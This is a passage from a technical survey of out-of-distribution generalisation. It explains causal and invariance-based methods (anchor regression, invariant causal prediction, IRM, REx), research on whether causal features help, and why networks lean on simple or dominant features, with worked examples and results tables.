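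These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and generally incompatible with each other. Veitch and colleagues added each one as a penalty when training BERT. On MNLI, the condition that matches the causal direction greatly improved worst-group accuracy and reduced average accuracy only slightly, while the other brought no improvement. On product reviews where the label again caused the text, the penalty that did not match the causal direction made predictions *more* sensitive to swapped adjectives.

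Counterfactual invariance can rule out a direct cause of the label. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers may find more helpful for that reason. Detail then causes helpfulness, the label, in every environment. But enthusiasm affects detail, so a predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore detail. For this reason, Veitch and colleagues prove, the best counterfactually invariant predictor does not always perform best in the worst case. It does under further conditions, chiefly that the parts of the text affected by Z (here, enthusiasm) add no information about the label, and that every value of Z occurs with at least two labels.

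### When direct causes are the safest choice

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues give the main theoretical argument for relying on an invariant set of features S. Suppose the test distribution can be any distribution that keeps P(Y | X_S) as it was in training (their theorem adds a technical condition on densities). In a linear model, the predictor that uses only S then has the lowest possible worst-case squared error over these distributions.

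This is because the set 𝒬 includes a distribution in which the other features carry no further information about the label. Under that distribution, no predictor has a lower error than the average of Y given X_S, even if it also uses those features. In the disease example, this is the case c = 0, where the model with the symptom has an error of 1.5 and the model without it has an error of 1.

Direct causes form an invariant set if environments differ only through interventions on variables other than the label. An intervention replaces a variable's equation, for instance when a new scanner changes how a symptom appears in the data. These interventions leave the label's own equation unchanged, so the label's distribution given its direct causes stays the same. If the interventions can be arbitrarily strong and can affect every feature, the causal coefficients give the best worst-case performance,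 since any feature that the label affects might become noise or reverse its correlation with the label.

Each of those conditions can fail. A hospital may change its criteria for a diagnosis, which alters the label's own equation. The data may also lack one of the causes. And the worst case may be so unlikely that protecting against it is not worthwhile. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues show that if c varies randomly around zero, the invariant predictor has an average error at least as low as that of a model trained on all features. If c varies around some other value, this is guaranteed only when c varies enough. Suppose the model (X + Z)/2 is applied to new populations in which c has mean 1 and standard deviation s. Its average error is 0.5 + s²/2, so dropping the symptom lowers the average error only if s is greater than 1.

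### Anchor regression

A developer who expects moderate shifts may want a predictor between the one that best fits the training data and the causal one. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method for linear models in which a single setting controls where the predictor falls between the two. The method uses an "anchor", a variable that no other variable in the model affects and that records a source of variation, such as the laboratory or period an example came from.

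Let r = Y − Xᵀb be the error of a linear model with coefficients b, and let P_A r be the part of that error which a linear function of A can predict. If A records the environment, P_A r is the model's average error in each one. Anchor regression chooses

b^γ = argmin over b of E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ · E[(P_A r)²]

With γ = 1, the two parts have equal weight and the result is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between environments. As γ approaches infinity, the solution approaches that of instrumental-variables regression, a method from economics that recovers the causal coefficients under some assumptions, chiefly that the anchor affects the label only through the features.

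Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for any b, this objective equals the largest expected squared error over a particular set of shifts. The shifts go in the directions in which the anchor moved the data during training, and the choice of γ sets how large a shift to prepare for. With a single anchor and a single feature, the shifts are at most √γ times as large as those seen in training.

In one of their examples, A is −1 or +1 with equal probability, H is a hidden variable, and

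X = A + H + ε_X
Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

where H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1. Because H raises both X and Y, least squares gives 5/3. Solving the objective gives b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), which moves from 5/3 at γ = 1 towards 1. At test, a constant shift t takes the place of A. The expected squared errors are then:

| Method | Coefficient | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 5 |
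|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 7.22 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 4.76 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same error whatever the shift. But it beats least squares only when the shift is more than twice as large as in training, and it beats anchor regression with γ = 5 only when the shift is more than about 3.5 times as large.

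It also protects against only one kind of change. If the hidden variable H moves by 2 instead, the causal coefficient has an error of 21, compared with 10.3 for least squares. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which the causal coefficient does worse than the alternatives at every size of shift. A developer who wants protection from changes in H needs an anchor that moved H during training.

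### Do causal features help on real data?

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has natural environments, such as racial groups in the diabetes task.

Nastl and Hardt used published research and expert advice to sort the features. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included those that plausibly affect the label, or that affect it and are affected by it. In five tasks, they also identified "anti-causal" features, which are effects of the label. Of the 25 features for diabetes, four were causal (including education and former smoking), 17 were at least arguably causal (including obesity),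 and six were anti-causal (including high blood pressure). They trained 42,000 models, selected the best by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, and tested them in new environments.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new environments, within the margin of error. The arguably causal features likewise did at least as well as the strictly causal ones in all 16. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less from the old environments to the new with all features than with causal features. It fell significantly less with causal features only for hospital mortality, where the causal models predicted the majority label. Adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had them, as the disease example would suggest if symptoms are reasonably stable.

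Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check whether mistakes in their sorting of features could explain the result. In every task but one, neither leaving out single causal features nor using any of 500 random subsets produced better results than using all the features. The exception was predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. The subsets that did better there all lacked the feature recording which skill the question tested, and that skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

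Nastl and Hardt say, with good reason, that this does not refute the theory. They think its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. The causal sets were also very small, with only 5 of 7,491 features for two hospital tasks. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models trained on the causal sets essentially predicted the majority label, so part of the gap reflects how weakly these features predict the label. The arguably causal sets are a fairer comparison, and in 15 tasks models trained on them lost about as much accuracy as models trained on the full set.

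In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that the features classed as causal were often not stable. They examined the three tasks with the largest gaps, using Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the label had changed. Many of the largest changes were in causal or arguably causal features, such as race and place of birth in the income task, while many non-causal features changed little or not at all. They concluded that the causal classifications were wrong or that hidden variables had interfered. The plots alone cannot establish this, because they show each feature separately, and one cause's relation to the label can change when the label's other causes become more or less common.

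They also ran a simulation with

y = ax + s · bᵀr + noise

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. The model with all features did better when s was still 1 at test, and the causal model did better when s was −1. If x and r are independent, the two models break even at s = ½, so r is worth using as long as it keeps more than half of its original effect. This explains how both sides can be right, although r appears in the equation for y and so behaves more like an unstable cause than a non-causal feature.

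Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden variables that affect both the features and the label. In their simulated example, the label rises with the feature within every environment, but the hidden variable has a different average in each. A regression on the pooled data then shows the label falling as the feature rises. Adding another feature that carries information about the hidden variable reduces the problem, whether or not that feature causes the label. This would explain why non-causal features helped Nastl and Hardt's models.

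A later presentation of this work suggests that the choice between all features and arguably causal ones matters less than the headline result implies. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues report in *When Shifts Happen* that boosted decision trees reached 69.9% accuracy in new environments with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. For three of the other four methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set. Most of the gain over causal features alone came from relaxing a very strict definition of a cause.

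### Robust to which changes?

Disputes over causal features, and over the other definitions, are partly about which changes to expect. Suppose the test data differ from the training data only because each feature k has extra measurement noise, independent of everything else, with variance v_k. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that the expected squared error of a linear model at test is then its training error plus Σ v_k b_k², where b_k is the coefficient of feature k. Minimising this sum gives ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks coefficients towards zero. It shrinks those of causes and effects alike, because the noise makes both less reliable.

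A well-known weakness can look large or small depending on the test set. In one reported comparison, a BERT model trained on MNLI was tested on sentence pairs that share most of their words, although the second sentence does not follow from the first. The model was right on 12.9% of such pairs in HANS, a hand-built test, but on 82.5% of those drawn from MNLI itself. The larger RoBERTa model scored 56.2% on the HANS pairs and 93.6% on the MNLI pairs. HANS may also contain unfamiliar sentence structures, so its low scores may not reflect reliance on shared words alone.

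A feature is robust only relative to a set 𝒬 of test distributions. If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, every feature that improves predictions is robust, including grass in the background of cow photos. No feature is robust if 𝒬 contains every possible distribution, because each feature's relation to the label reverses in at least one of them. A developer has to choose a set between these extremes, which requires knowing where the model will be used.

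## Can training on several environments identify the robust features?

If a feature's relation to the label differs between the hospitals that supplied the training data, it may well differ at the next hospital too. A developer could therefore drop every feature whose relation to the label varies between training environments. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends this idea in general terms, on the grounds that a probability belongs to a single distribution, whereas invariance holds across distributions. Even with suitably varied environments, a developer still needs a method that can find the stable features.

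### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical test. For linear models, they assume that some set of features S satisfies

Y = μ + Σ_{k in S} γ_k X_k + ε

in every environment, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of the noise ε, which must be independent of the features in S. The direct causes of the label form such a set, provided that no environment changes the label's own equation. A researcher doesn't need to know which of the other variables each environment changed.

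The method tests every possible set of features and returns the features common to all the sets that pass. In the earlier example of a risk factor, a disease and a symptom, suppose that two hospitals differ only in how much the risk factor varies between patients. The symptom alone fails the test. The empty set fails too, because the severity of the disease varies more in one hospital than in the other. The risk factor passes, both alone and together with the symptom. The method therefore returns only the risk factor, even though both features together predict better. If the two hospitals had identical distributions, all four sets would pass and the method would avoid a wrong answer by returning no features.

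Testing every set is impractical with many features, since 30 features form more than a billion sets. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that the difficulty extends beyond this method. Deciding whether two environments share any non-trivial invariant solution is NP-hard even for linear models, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The paper offers a method that is efficient and works under additional conditions, and that, like anchor regression, has a setting that moves the solution between the most predictive model and the causal one.

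The test is also hard to apply to images, because it needs meaningful variables as input and a single pixel has no stable relation to the label "cow".

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to learn stable features from raw inputs. They divide a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If R^e is the expected loss in environment e, IRM solves

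min over Φ and w of Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

The same classifier must therefore be the best possible for each environment separately. With the usual loss functions, examples with the same features must then have the same average label in every environment. This condition is weaker than the one Peters and colleagues test because it allows the amount of noise to vary between environments.

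Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which X₁ causes a label Y, and Y causes X₂. The variances of X₁ and of the noise in Y are both 10 in one environment and both 20 in the other. If a model uses both features, the best coefficients for X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment but 0.05 and 0.95 in the second, so no single set of coefficients is best in both. The best coefficient for a model that uses only X₁ is 1 in both environments.

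Solving this problem directly is hard, because every candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

min over Φ of Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (dR^e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ produces the prediction, and w is a single number fixed at 1. If multiplying all predictions by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the derivative of that loss with respect to w is not zero, and the model incurs a penalty weighted by λ. If w were not fixed, a model could reduce the penalty without changing any prediction by shrinking Φ and enlarging w.

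In Coloured MNIST, if we code the labels as −1 and +1 and use half the squared error as the loss, a model that outputs a for red and −a for green has a derivative of a² − 0.8a in the environment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and a² − 0.6a where it agrees 80% of the time. Only a = 0 makes both derivatives zero. For a model that uses shape, the derivative is a² − 0.5a in both environments, so the penalty is also zero at a = 0.5.

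Arjovsky and colleagues' results for IRMv1 appear here beside the earlier figures for ERM and for shape alone:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible shape-only model | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 thus recovered most of what a model can achieve with shape alone. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues had used accuracy in the test environment to choose IRMv1's settings. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly chosen settings and squared error. IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM, but choosing the settings on the training environments would have produced a model notably worse than one that always outputs zero.

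### Risk extrapolation

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a different criterion, under which a model should have similar losses in all m training environments. The simpler version of this method, known as REx, penalises the variance of the losses:

min over θ of Σ_e R_e(θ) + β · Var(R_1(θ), …, R_m(θ))

In Coloured MNIST, colour alone gives error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training environments, while shape gives 25% in both. A method that minimised the worst training error would therefore rely on colour. The other version of REx minimises the largest weighted sum of the training losses, where the weights add up to 1 and some may be negative. With weights of 2 and −1, the largest sum for colour is 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, which is the error colour would produce in an environment where it agrees with the label 70% of the time. The weighted sum for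 shape is still 25%, so this version of REx relies on shape.

REx can also help when only the mix of inputs changes, where IRM is not expected to improve on ERM. REx works less well if some environments are noisier than others. If one hospital's diagnoses contain more errors, even an ideal model has a higher loss there, and REx can equalise the losses by making predictions worse at the other hospitals.

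### How many environments are enough?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM in a model of the data where the label shifts the average of every feature. The shift is the same in all environments for core features, but differs between environments for spurious ones. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best stable predictor when there are more environments than spurious features, under mild conditions. When there are as many environments as spurious features, or fewer, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training loss than the best stable predictor, so IRM selects the wrong predictor even with unlimited data.

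Suppose background and lighting are both spurious and equally noisy. In one training environment, the label shifts the background by 3 and the lighting by 1, and in the other it shifts them by 1 and 3. Their sum shifts by 4 in both, so it looks like a stable feature. If both shifts were −1 at test, the sum would point to the wrong label. A third training environment with shifts of 1 and 1 would reveal the problem, because the sum would shift by only 2. But a photograph has many more than two incidental properties, and few datasets have more environments than incidental properties.

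Other results suggest that this requirement is stricter than necessary when spurious features vary in a simple way. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different environments are enough for the exact form of IRM in a simplified Coloured MNIST, which has a single spurious feature. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, a few environments can also be enough if many spurious features vary together in a structured way. But no amount of data can identify the stable features if the label shifts the spurious ones identically in every training environment.

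How a developer divides the data therefore matters a great deal. Arjovsky and colleagues note that random halves of one dataset don't differ enough, while splitting on an arbitrary variable can destroy the stable relation. Splitting by the label itself is an extreme case, because even shape then no longer has the same relation to the label in both parts. Some methods infer the environments by clustering, but *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) warns that the clusters may not match the real environments. For tests on text, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) builds environments that deliberately differ in the strength of the spurious correlation. This is a sensible way to test IRM, but it requires already knowing which feature is spurious.

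### A small penalty does not guarantee invariance

For inputs that mix the features in a nonlinear way, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that almost satisfies IRM's condition and still fails. The model uses only core features on inputs near the training environments and behaves like an ERM model on all others. With 100 spurious features, one version differs from the best stable predictor on fewer than four in a million training inputs, so its penalty is tiny and a developer would need a very large sample to detect the difference. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it matches the ERM model on nearly all inputs, and if the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong on almost all of them. Similar results hold for REx and other alternatives to IRM. The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that training would find it, but this is enough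 to show that a small penalty does not in general guarantee that a model will keep relying on core features in new environments.

Kamath and colleagues found, in a much simpler setting, that the penalty can lead to a model that isn't truly invariant. They changed the simplified Coloured MNIST so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. A truly invariant model outputs 0.8 or −0.8 depending on shape. With a very large λ, IRMv1 instead arrives at a model whose output has size 0.96 when shape and colour agree and 0.29 when they conflict.

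This happens because the penalty only measures whether scaling all predictions by the same factor would help. The correct outputs are 0.95 when the features agree and 0.38 when they conflict in the 80% environment, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the 75% environment. The model is too confident when the features agree and not confident enough when they conflict. These two errors cancel in the derivative, so the penalty is zero.

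If colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time at test time, the model's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the truly invariant model. All three still follow shape when it conflicts with colour, so they have the same accuracy, and the extra loss comes from their confidence in their predictions. Adding training environments doesn't help if colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each. When Kamath and colleagues trained actual networks on images with these correlations, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

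Making λ very large also causes trouble because of sampling error. In a finite sample, shape might agree with the label in 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% of images from three environments, although the true rate is 75% in each. In an example with these rates, if the penalty's condition had to hold exactly, IRM would choose a model that always outputs zero. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ.

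*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a similar collapse in experiments. On two versions of Coloured MNIST, one implementation of IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 in both training and test, the same as a model that gives every label a probability of 50%. An alternative penalty reduced the test loss to 0.64 on one version and 0.29 on the other. So some of IRMv1's failures come from its particular penalty and how researchers optimise it.

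### When core features already determine the label

The flipped labels in Coloured MNIST help IRM, because colour then contains information about the label that shape lacks. In most datasets labelled by people, the object determines the label, as the bird does in Waterbirds. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) explain why IRM may then offer no advantage over ERM. A classifier that makes no errors in any training environment is optimal in all of them, so it satisfies IRM's condition even if it also uses the background.

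Suppose the core and spurious features are each 0 or 1 in training, and the label equals the core feature. The rule "predict 1 if core + 0.5 × spurious is more than 0.75" is then right for all four combinations. It stays right however the correlation between the features changes, as long as both are still 0 or 1. But if the spurious feature is 2 at test, the rule wrongly predicts 1 when the core feature is 0. Ahuja and colleagues prove that both ERM and IRM can fail in this way when spurious features take new values.

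They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee the right answer for test examples whose core features fall in a gap between the two classes in the training data, because several boundaries fit that data equally well. In linear regression, by contrast, IRM can succeed even when the core features take entirely new values at test.

Their remedy for unfamiliar spurious values uses the information bottleneck, a principle that favours representations which keep what is needed to predict the label and as little else as possible. If the spurious feature in the example agrees with the core feature 90% of the time, the two together contain about 1.47 bits of information, while the core feature alone contains 1 bit and predicts the label just as well. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues add the variance of the model's output to IRMv1:

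min over Φ of Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (dR^e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² + γ · Var(Φ) ]

Compression alone can favour the wrong feature. If the core signal consists of two noisy features and a single spurious feature predicts the label better, the spurious feature is both simpler and more accurate, and only the invariance penalty counts against it. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend the combination, IB-IRM, when nobody knows whether the core features determine the label. They compared it with ERM, IRM and IB-ERM, which adds only the compression term to ERM, on synthetic tasks that included these two:

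| Core features | Environments | ERM error | IRM error | IB-ERM error | IB-IRM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determine the label | 3 | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Determine the label | 6 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 43% |
| Only partly informative | 3 | 48% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| Only partly informative | 6 | 33% | 14% | 26% | 19% |

The compression term clearly helps when core features determine the label. The combination is less reliable than the theory suggests, because it failed with six environments on a task that IB-ERM had almost solved.

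Results outside synthetic data are also mixed. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2021 study of natural language inference in which IRM improved little on ERM, and a 2024 study in which the bottleneck version of IRM gave consistently calibrated predictions across data sources. According to the paper, IRM's benefit depends on sample size and on how common and strong the spurious correlation is.

### Invariance penalties need features that ERM has already learned

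An invariance penalty can only help if the network has learned a stable feature. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study how a two-layer network learns one stable and one spurious feature. They prove that ERM learns both, but learns the spurious one faster if it has the stronger correlation with the label. A heavy IRMv1 penalty from the start of training prevents the network from learning either. After enough ERM training, the same penalty strengthens the stable feature and weakens the spurious one. If ERM has barely learned the stable feature, IRMv1 weakens it further.

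This explains why the results of invariance methods depend so much on how long researchers train with ERM first. It also suggests improving the features before applying a penalty. Chen and colleagues' method, FeAT, trains in rounds. After each round, it separates the training examples the model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. The next round concentrates on the misclassified examples, where other features are more likely to be useful, while preserving accuracy on the rest.

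To compare the features, Chen and colleagues froze them and trained only the classifier on top with IRMv1. On the original Coloured MNIST, test accuracy was 59.8% with ERM's features and 70.6% with FeAT's. On a version with the correlations from Kamath and colleagues' example, it was 73.8% with ERM's features and 82.3% with FeAT's. However, a third round of FeAT on the original dataset reduced test accuracy from 70.6% to 10.1%, although the problem could be detected from a drop in accuracy on the examples FeAT was supposed to preserve.

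The differences were smaller on six real-world datasets from WILDS, a collection of tasks with natural shifts such as new hospitals or camera sites. Starting from ERM's features, IRMv1 changed the main score by less than 1.5 points on five of them. On the sixth, CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8%. Ordinary training on FeAT's features, with no invariance penalty, reached 68.1% on that dataset.

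## Why do neural networks lean on one dominant feature?

An invariance penalty can strengthen a stable feature only if the network has already learned it, and the network may barely learn it if the data also contain an easier feature. In Coloured MNIST, networks rely on colour because it predicts the training labels better than shape does. But networks often rely on one feature even when another predicts the label equally well or better. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to fit data with simple functions and easily learned features.

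### Simple features can crowd out complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah and colleagues measured how simple a feature is by the smallest number of linear pieces that a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, since a single threshold separates the classes. In a "five-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four pieces.

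Researchers trained networks on inputs with one linear feature and many five-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. When they shuffled the linear feature across examples, the networks could no longer tell the classes apart. When they shuffled all the slab features at once, the networks still separated the classes perfectly. This happened even with 249 slab features and a single linear one. Once the researchers removed the linear feature, networks reached 100% accuracy with the slab features, so those features were not too hard to learn.

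The joined MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, described earlier, show the same pattern with real pictures. Each image in one class paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and each image in the other paired a 1 with a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet50, all ignored the photographs, and shuffling the photographs barely changed even the networks' confidence. A developer who watched for low confidence would therefore miss images whose two halves contradicted each other.

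In another experiment, the simple linear feature could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each of several complex seven-slab features could predict all of them. The networks still used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on test data, so simplicity bias reduced their accuracy even without distribution shift. Neither averaging several networks nor training on adversarial examples made them use the complex features.

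Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature and a three-slab feature. In a three-slab feature, one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides. Examples on the left and right have the same label but push a weight in opposite directions, so early in training their effects roughly cancel. With a linear feature, all examples push the weight the same way. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses this difference to explain why networks trained on images learned from a few coarse, low-frequency components even though the many fine-grained ones predicted the label better.

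A network that relies on a simple feature may still learn something about complex ones. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) trained a network on ten classes of images that each joined a digit to a photograph. Each digit always appeared with the same kind of photograph. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's features to recognise photographs paired with random digits. Its accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with 10% for guessing and about 90% for a network trained on photographs alone.

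With a mild penalty on the simple classifier's weights, its accuracy fell by about 8 points between the 64th and 256th passes through the training data. Without the penalty, its accuracy did not fall, but the weights became much larger. This suggests that the information about the photographs had weakened but not disappeared. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports a way to find networks that do use the photographs, by keeping only the top-ranked components of what a network has learned.

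Shah and colleagues conjecture that spurious features tend to be the simple ones, which would explain many failures under distribution shift. But the simpler feature can also be the stable one, as colour is in Lin and colleagues' MCOLOR.

### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trace the neglect of slower features to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. For labels of −1 and +1, the loss on one example is

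ℓ = log(1 + exp(−y · f(x)))

where f(x) is the network's output. Its derivative is

dℓ/df = −y · (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. An example therefore affects training in proportion to 1 − p. At the start, p is about 0.5 for every example. The network soon learns the fastest feature, which raises p on every example that this feature classifies correctly. Once p reaches 0.99, the factor 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01. It falls for all the features in the example, including those that the network has barely begun to learn, and their weights then almost stop changing.

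A small logistic model shows the effect. Suppose the signs of two features always match the label in training, but one feature has values of ±3 and the other has values of ±1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent gives the stronger feature three times the weight, so it contributes nine times as much to the output. When the model is 99% confident, its output has a magnitude of about 4.6, and the weaker feature contributes only 0.46 of this, compared with 2.3 if both features had values of ±1. If the stronger feature reverses at test, the model predicts the wrong label with about 97.5% confidence, even though the weaker feature still matches the label every time.

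Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature "starves" another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in their weights, when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples. If the features occur in separate examples, learning one doesn't reduce the network's response to the other.

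They also trained a two-layer network on points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Its boundary ran very close to the data, although a curved one would have left much more room. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

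Later proofs extend the result to networks that do not behave linearly. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), the label is the XOR of two features, and a spurious feature also predicts it. If the spurious feature always matches the label, it suppresses learning of the XOR, even with about enough examples to learn the XOR alone. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that very wide networks learn a spurious feature faster than the core feature early in training if the spurious feature has a stronger signal.

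Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that follows the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so training does not push it to learn chess. In their view, the problem is that the network fails to learn chess as well, not that it learns the arrows. Their remedy, a penalty on large outputs called spectral decoupling, is therefore meant to add the neglected features without removing the dominant one.

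### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

Starvation is easiest to understand when the features agree in every example. In Waterbirds, however, the background is misleading in 240 of the 4,795 training images. A network that follows the background gets these images wrong, so their gradients stay large until it learns something else about them, perhaps how to recognise the birds.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why models use spurious features even in tasks that seem designed to prevent it. In their "easy-to-learn" tasks, the core features determine the label and have the same distribution everywhere. The spurious feature takes two values in training, does not always match the label, and is independent of the core features given the label. The input keeps the core and spurious features separate.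 The usual explanations for relying on a spurious feature don't apply here, because it adds no information that the core features lack, and a linear classifier can use the core features without difficulty.

Yet models still fail when correlations change between training and test. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* describes an experiment that added a line to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose colour correlated with the class during training. A ResNet's accuracy fell from about 85% on the training distribution to about 73% at test. The paper identifies two causes, which it calls geometric and statistical skew.

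**Geometric skew** concerns how hard the exceptions are to fit. In the linear classifier used here, the spurious feature is −1 or +1 and has weight w_sp. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that still give every training example an output of at least 1 in the correct direction. Nagarajan and colleagues observed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that such a classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples, perhaps because a larger sample contains more unusual ones.

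There are then two ways to fit the data. The classifier can use the core features for every example, which requires large weights. Or it can use the spurious feature for most examples and core features for the few exceptions, which requires much smaller ones. Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. The weight on the spurious feature then satisfies

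1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, w_sp is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature changes the output by twice this weight, or at least 1.2, enough to misclassify a training example whose output was 1. If r is 0.9, w_sp is at most 0.11, so reversing the feature cannot change the classification of any training example. The exceptions therefore prevent such errors only if fitting them is nearly as demanding as fitting the whole dataset. A couple of hundred images may be too few for that.

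**Statistical skew** comes from how gradient descent reaches a solution. Suppose the core and spurious features are each ±1, the core feature always equals the label, and the spurious feature equals it with probability p. There is no geometric skew here, and the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature for any p below 1. But every example has the same influence at the start of training, so the first step changes the spurious weight 2p − 1 times as much as the core weight, or 90% as much when p = 0.95.

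Training then corrects the imbalance very slowly. This example has an exact solution for continuous-time training from zero weights under the exponential loss, exp(−y · f(x)), which behaves much like cross-entropy. The spurious weight settles at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.47, while the core weight keeps growing logarithmically with training time t. The spurious weight is still 24% as large as the core weight at t = 1,000 and 11% at t = 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this ratio shrinks at the same logarithmic rate in all easy-to-learn tasks without geometric skew, and more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger.

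In this tiny example, reversing the spurious feature would cause no errors, because the core weight is always larger. Errors would occur only if the spurious signal also became stronger, by a factor of more than four at t = 1,000. The example shows why gradient descent retains some reliance on a useless feature, but how much harm this does depends on the test data.

To isolate statistical skew in real networks, the researchers made two copies of the same images and added a spurious feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They repeated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. This leaves the geometry unchanged because it adds no new images to fit. Networks trained on this dataset were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on equal numbers of both copies, for MNIST digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs.

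Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that linear models do not rely on the spurious feature in these tasks if neither skew is present. They do not extend this guarantee to deep networks or harder tasks. They conclude that models fail under spurious correlations for more than one reason.

### Predictive features and available features

The background usually covers more of an image than the object does, so the two can differ in more than how well they predict the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the correct label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They criticise the measure of feature strength in Pezeshki and colleagues' theory for mixing the two.

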